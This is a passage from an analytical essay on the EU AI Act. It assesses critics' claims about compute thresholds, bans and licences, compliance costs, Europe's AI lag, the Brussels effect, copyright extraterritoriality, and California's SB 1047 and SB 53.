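The smaller model would also cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. Training a model to that threshold cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), so few small companies were likely to reach it by accident.

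A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

Providers of these models can follow the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice to show that they comply. They commit to writing a framework for finding and reducing systemic risks, and to reporting to the AI Office on how they applied it to each new model. Under the chapter, they must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over AI.

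Loss of control, the doomers' central worry, now appears in official European guidance. But companies also influenced the Code. Large firms pressed the Commission to weaken it, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory report covered by Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Kroet also notes that the US government objected to the Code.

### Bans and licences

Much of Weiss-Blatt's article is about proposals far more drastic than the Act. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wanted a "strict licensing regime" and criminal liability for developers. Another proposal called for a 20-year pause. The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, wanted to ban the open release of advanced models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more.

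The Act does none of this. A developer doesn't need a licence to train or release a general-purpose model, though it must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold. That threshold is the same as the one in the think tank's proposed ban, but the Act lets a company publish the weights of a model above it. The extra duties could still be awkward for open models, because a company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

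The Commission can demand changes to a model or remove it from the market, a serious power but a much weaker one than requiring permission in advance. In 2022, FLI had asked for something closer to a licence, with an outside body assessing every general-purpose system before sale.

The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on Parliament's Passage of the EU AI Act* (2024) welcomed the systemic-risk duties as "common-sense precautions". Weiss-Blatt could fairly cite this as a sign that doomers liked the law, but they got only part of what they wanted, and that part is the easiest to defend.

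### Do the thresholds look ridiculous now?

Weiss-Blatt's most persuasive argument compares past predictions of danger with what happened. The Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open-source models above 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Meta's Llama 2 exceeded that limit and would have been illegal, but its release led to no catastrophe. "It was ridiculous back then; it looks more ridiculous now," Weiss-Blatt wrote of the proposals to restrict models above such thresholds.

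She returned to the subject in December 2025 and noted that an activist group, Stop AI, had once warned of doom above 10^23 FLOP and later proposed life imprisonment for exceeding 10^25. By then, she wrote, tens of models had passed the higher figure. It is reasonable to trust people's next threshold less when they have repeatedly predicted disasters that didn't happen.

This is a good argument against anyone who wanted to ban Llama 2, but a weaker one against the Act, which treats 10^25 FLOP as a reason to test a model and does not predict what the tests will find. One of Weiss-Blatt's readers also objected in the comments that few people had expected a catastrophe within a year. A better objection to the EU's threshold is that it may become outdated. It was meant to identify the most advanced models, but unless the Commission raises it, a growing share of the models above it will not be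 among the most advanced.

The dangers have also become easier to demonstrate. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, reported that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. The evidence on biology is weaker. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that AI help made no significant difference to whether 153 novices could complete a core set of laboratory tasks. The hacking result is a good reason to test powerful models for that ability, but neither study shows that extinction is likely or that 10^25 is the right number.

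## Do the rules hold back AI in Europe and spread beyond it?

Europe is well behind the United States in AI, but the gap opened long before the AI Act. The Act may still slow young European companies, mostly through duties for high-risk AI systems that do not apply until December 2027. It gives AI companies little reason to leave Europe, because companies based elsewhere must also follow most of its rules if they want European customers. California has since passed its own AI safety law, though it seems to have acted mainly for its own reasons.

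### Moody's prediction

Writing on Techdirt, Moody expected the EU to become a "backwater" for AI if Parliament's copyright amendment survived, because the amendment would "inevitably" encourage AI companies to set up elsewhere.

The prediction was never directly tested, because the final law requires a much lighter training-data summary. Under this lighter rule, most of the major developers signed the Code of Practice instead of leaving the European market. In September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models took effect, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Bruegel, which dislikes the EU's copyright rules, judged at the time that the final Code would maintain AI's growth "for now".

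On the other hand, Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European ones. Europe could fairly be called a backwater already on that count, but the cost of complying with the Act cannot explain it, because no duty under the Act applied in 2024. Companies may have held back because they expected the rules, which is a more plausible version of Moody's argument but much harder to check.

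### Mazzini, Draghi and Altman

Weiss-Blatt's review of 2024 for Techdirt argues that the people in charge were already having second thoughts. Her strongest evidence comes from Mazzini, the Act's lead drafter, who told Bloomberg that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high" and that some European companies might decide the Act gave them too little legal certainty to go ahead.

Mazzini was guessing about what companies might do, and he hedged, but his worry about uncertainty has held up well. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which helped bring about the AI Omnibus. A rule whose details are missing is much harder to plan for than a strict rule whose requirements are known, particularly for a start-up that has to tell investors when it can start selling.

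Weiss-Blatt also cites Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Draghi called regulatory barriers "particularly onerous in the tech sector, especially for young companies". His complaint was about European regulation in general. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

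In a speech a year later, Draghi was more specific. He called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and wanted the EU to pause the high-risk duties until it better understood their drawbacks. But he also said the first bans had taken effect without major complications and the Code had helped clarify developers' responsibilities. So he supports Weiss-Blatt on the Act as a whole but not on the rules for general-purpose models, the part she blames on panic.

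The weakest evidence concerns Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which was not available in the EU when it launched in December 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wanted to offer its products in Europe but "also [had] to comply with regulation". Weiss-Blatt concedes in a footnote that Altman probably meant a "mixed salad" of the AI Act and older laws, such as the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

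The AI Act probably had little to do with Sora's delay in the EU. None of the Act's duties applied yet, and OpenAI also held Sora back from the United Kingdom, which does not apply the Act. OpenAI released Sora in both on 28 February 2025, less than three months after the launch and five months before the duties for general-purpose models began.

Other delays from that period also involved older laws. In June 2024, Apple blamed the DMA when it postponed its AI features for European iPhones. Meta's decision the next month to withhold models that process images followed a dispute over using Europeans' data for training, which is a GDPR matter. These cases support a broader complaint that European rules together delay some products, but they don't show what the AI Act adds to those delays.

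### What does compliance cost?

The high-risk duties have not started, so nobody can yet measure what they cost companies of different sizes. The available figures are forecasts, and they vary a lot depending on what they include. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance.

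A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank Centre for European Policy Studies, also estimated the cost of a quality management system. This consists of the internal procedures a provider needs to show that it designs, tests and monitors its products properly. A company starting from nothing would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

This is largely a fixed cost, so it falls hardest on small companies. If two companies both had to pay the full amount, the set-up cost would be:

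- 10–17% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of €2 million
- 0.1–0.2% for a company with revenue of €200 million.

The real difference should be smaller, because the Act lets the smallest companies use a simplified system and a maker of medical devices probably already has a system. Weiss-Blatt's worry about young companies is still reasonable here. A start-up selling software that ranks job applicants could face a large cost before its first sale, while an established competitor could spread the same cost over many products.

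The duties for general-purpose models work differently. Most start-ups build on another company's model, and under the Commission's guidelines they become the provider of a new one only if they retrain it using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Start-ups below that threshold do not have to write a training-data summary or assess systemic risks. The duties on the original provider may also help them, as FLI argued in 2022.

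### Other reasons for Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks critics are wrong to blame European regulation for the gap with the United States. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she attributes the gap to four other causes.

The first is funding, because European companies depend more on banks, which are reluctant to lend to a start-up with no profits or collateral. According to Draghi's report, funds in the EU raise 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the United States. Bradford also points to bankruptcy laws that are harsh on founders whose companies fail. The prospect of spending years paying off a failed company's debts discourages people from starting risky ones. Her other two causes are a market still split by national laws and languages, and Europe's difficulty in attracting skilled migrants.

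The timing supports Bradford's argument. Weiss-Blatt cites a popular chart by Andrew McAfee of MIT that shows Europe's young companies are worth far less than America's. But the chart counts any company founded in the past fifty years as young, and the AI Act can't have caused a gap that took decades to open. Draghi's report found that close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Moody predicted departures like these, but these happened before the Act, and the report links them to funding and the chance to grow in a bigger market.

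Even if other things caused most of the gap, as Bradford argues, the Act could still do harm. The causes can also make each other worse, since €200,000 of compliance work is a bigger problem for a start-up that cannot raise money. Draghi blames both finance and regulation, which seems closer to the truth than blaming either alone.

### Can companies escape by moving?

Bradford is best known for naming the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become the standard elsewhere. This can happen when companies apply the rules worldwide because that is easier than running separate versions, or when other governments copy them.

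In Bradford's account, the first route requires the EU to have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and rules stricter than those elsewhere. The rules also have to cover something that can't easily move away. A rule about what companies may sell to European consumers meets this condition because the consumers stay in Europe, whereas investors can avoid a tax on investment by taking their money to another country. Finally, it has to be impractical or expensive for a company to treat Europe separately.

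Since the first proposal in 2021, the AI Act has covered providers that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. A French developer that moved to California would still have to publish a training-data summary for any model it offered in Europe. It could avoid this duty only by giving up its European customers, which it could do without moving. This seriously weakens Moody's prediction that the rule would drive companies away.

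Companies can treat Europe separately under some rules but not others. OpenAI could hold Sora back from Europe for a few months. Rules about training are harder to confine to one region, because a developer is unlikely to train a second expensive model just for Europe.

Copyright looked like an exception because it is territorial, meaning each country's law governs the copying that happens there. A company could therefore train its model in a country with looser rules and sell it everywhere. According to *The AI Act* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, EU negotiators apparently had this in mind when they added new copyright provisions late in the talks.

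The European Commission's *Recital 106*, in the Act's preamble, states that a provider selling a general-purpose model in the EU should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the training took place. Its stated purpose is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards.

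Read literally, this is a strong form of the Brussels effect. Freshfields notes that a developer might have to respect opt-outs everywhere, unless it keeps the model out of the EU. Copyright owners outside Europe might also benefit, since the Act does not limit the duty to European works. For example, an American photographer could then use the European rule to keep pictures out of a model that an American company trains in Texas.

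It is doubtful that the recital can do this. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, uses an example from the scholar Alexander Peukert. A company trains a model in Japan, ignores European opt-outs, and offers the model in the EU. If a European copyright owner sues over the training, the court may not have jurisdiction. If it does, it should apply Japanese law, which the company has probably obeyed.

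Some lawyers reply that the recital is a condition for entering the market, like a safety standard for imported toys. Quintais objects that recitals are not binding and cannot change copyright law. The binding article requires only a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in his view that law does not apply to copying in Japan. A suggested compromise would apply the duty when a developer scrapes websites hosted on servers in the EU. But many websites store copies on servers around the world, so it is often unclear where the copying happened.

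Meta and Google helped fund the project behind Quintais's paper, and his conclusion suits them. But he wrote the paper with academic independence, and his point about recitals is standard EU law.

If Quintais is right, a company can gain something by training outside Europe, but it can still keep its offices and researchers in Paris. The dispute also doesn't help Moody much, because the training-data summary is a separate duty that applies wherever the training took place.

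Training abroad also carries legal risk. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued over six well-known songs that Suno copied from YouTube. The court held that both the training in the United States and the copies of the songs stored in the model on German servers were unlawful. It also held that complying with the AI Act would not be a defence.

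However, the court judged the American training under American law, not European law. It found that "fair use", the US rule that permits some copying without permission, did not apply because simple prompts produced music very similar to the originals. The case is also a narrow precedent, since the court relied on a German law that only collecting societies like GEMA can use to bring such claims, and Suno can appeal.

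How much a company gains by leaving also depends on how strict the European rules are. Szpunar called some of his views on training provisional, but if the Court of Justice follows them, a developer that trains abroad would mainly gain access to works whose owners have opted out. That could still be a lot of material if Bruegel's estimate of opt-outs is right.

In *The Battle for Data*, a study that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) accepts that Europe would gain more economically from a copyright exception with no opt-out. But Biga considers the opt-out a "balanced approach" that lets AI companies work without major barriers to data. Meta has reason to like this conclusion, because the study mainly compares the opt-out with stricter rules, such as requiring a licence for every work. Even so, the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that copyright law is driving AI out of Europe.

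### Did California copy Europe?

Weiss-Blatt fears that other governments will copy the EU's rules. She wrote in Techdirt that California had tried to "mimic the EU" with SB 1047, and that its capital, Sacramento, had become "America's Brussels". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later, after her article appeared, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

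| | AI Act (models with systemic risk) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the developer must publish it |
| Ability to shut the model down | No specific duty | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No |
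| Reporting serious incidents | Yes | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

SB 1047 resembles the EU's rules for the most powerful models, but it has a clear American history. Wiener introduced an outline of the idea in September 2023, three months before the EU reached its deal. The bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP was the same as in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and ten times the EU's. Weiss-Blatt herself writes that Wiener worked on the bill with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American group. This fits her claim that doomers influenced the bill, but it makes Brussels a less likely source.

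The veto doesn't fit her account very well either. Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Most of the AI Act is organised around that distinction, so in this respect Newsom was asking for something more like the European approach.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report shaped SB 53. The new law dropped SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements and spared smaller developers most of the work, which addresses much of the criticism that the earlier bill would hurt start-ups. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report on new models and protect whistleblowers.

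These duties resemble those in the EU's Code of Practice, which came out two months before Newsom signed the law. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already published similar safety plans in 2023, so both California and the EU could have drawn on what companies were doing.

The companies' requests are better evidence of European influence. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers that signed the EU's Code as complying with California's requirements too. Bradford had described years earlier how a company that has paid to meet the EU's standard would rather have the same standard at home than pay again for a different one. OpenAI did not get this into SB 53, but its request shows how the first route can lead to the second.

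Colorado's AI law of May 2024 is a more convincing example of copying. It covers "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan, and puts duties on both the developer and the user of the system. This is much closer to the main part of the AI Act than anything in SB 1047. Colorado's lawmakers later postponed the law, as the EU did with its own high-risk rules.

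California also adopted a version of the rule that Moody attacked. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted material. The law took effect in January 2026, so a company can no longer avoid describing its training data by moving from Europe to Silicon Valley.
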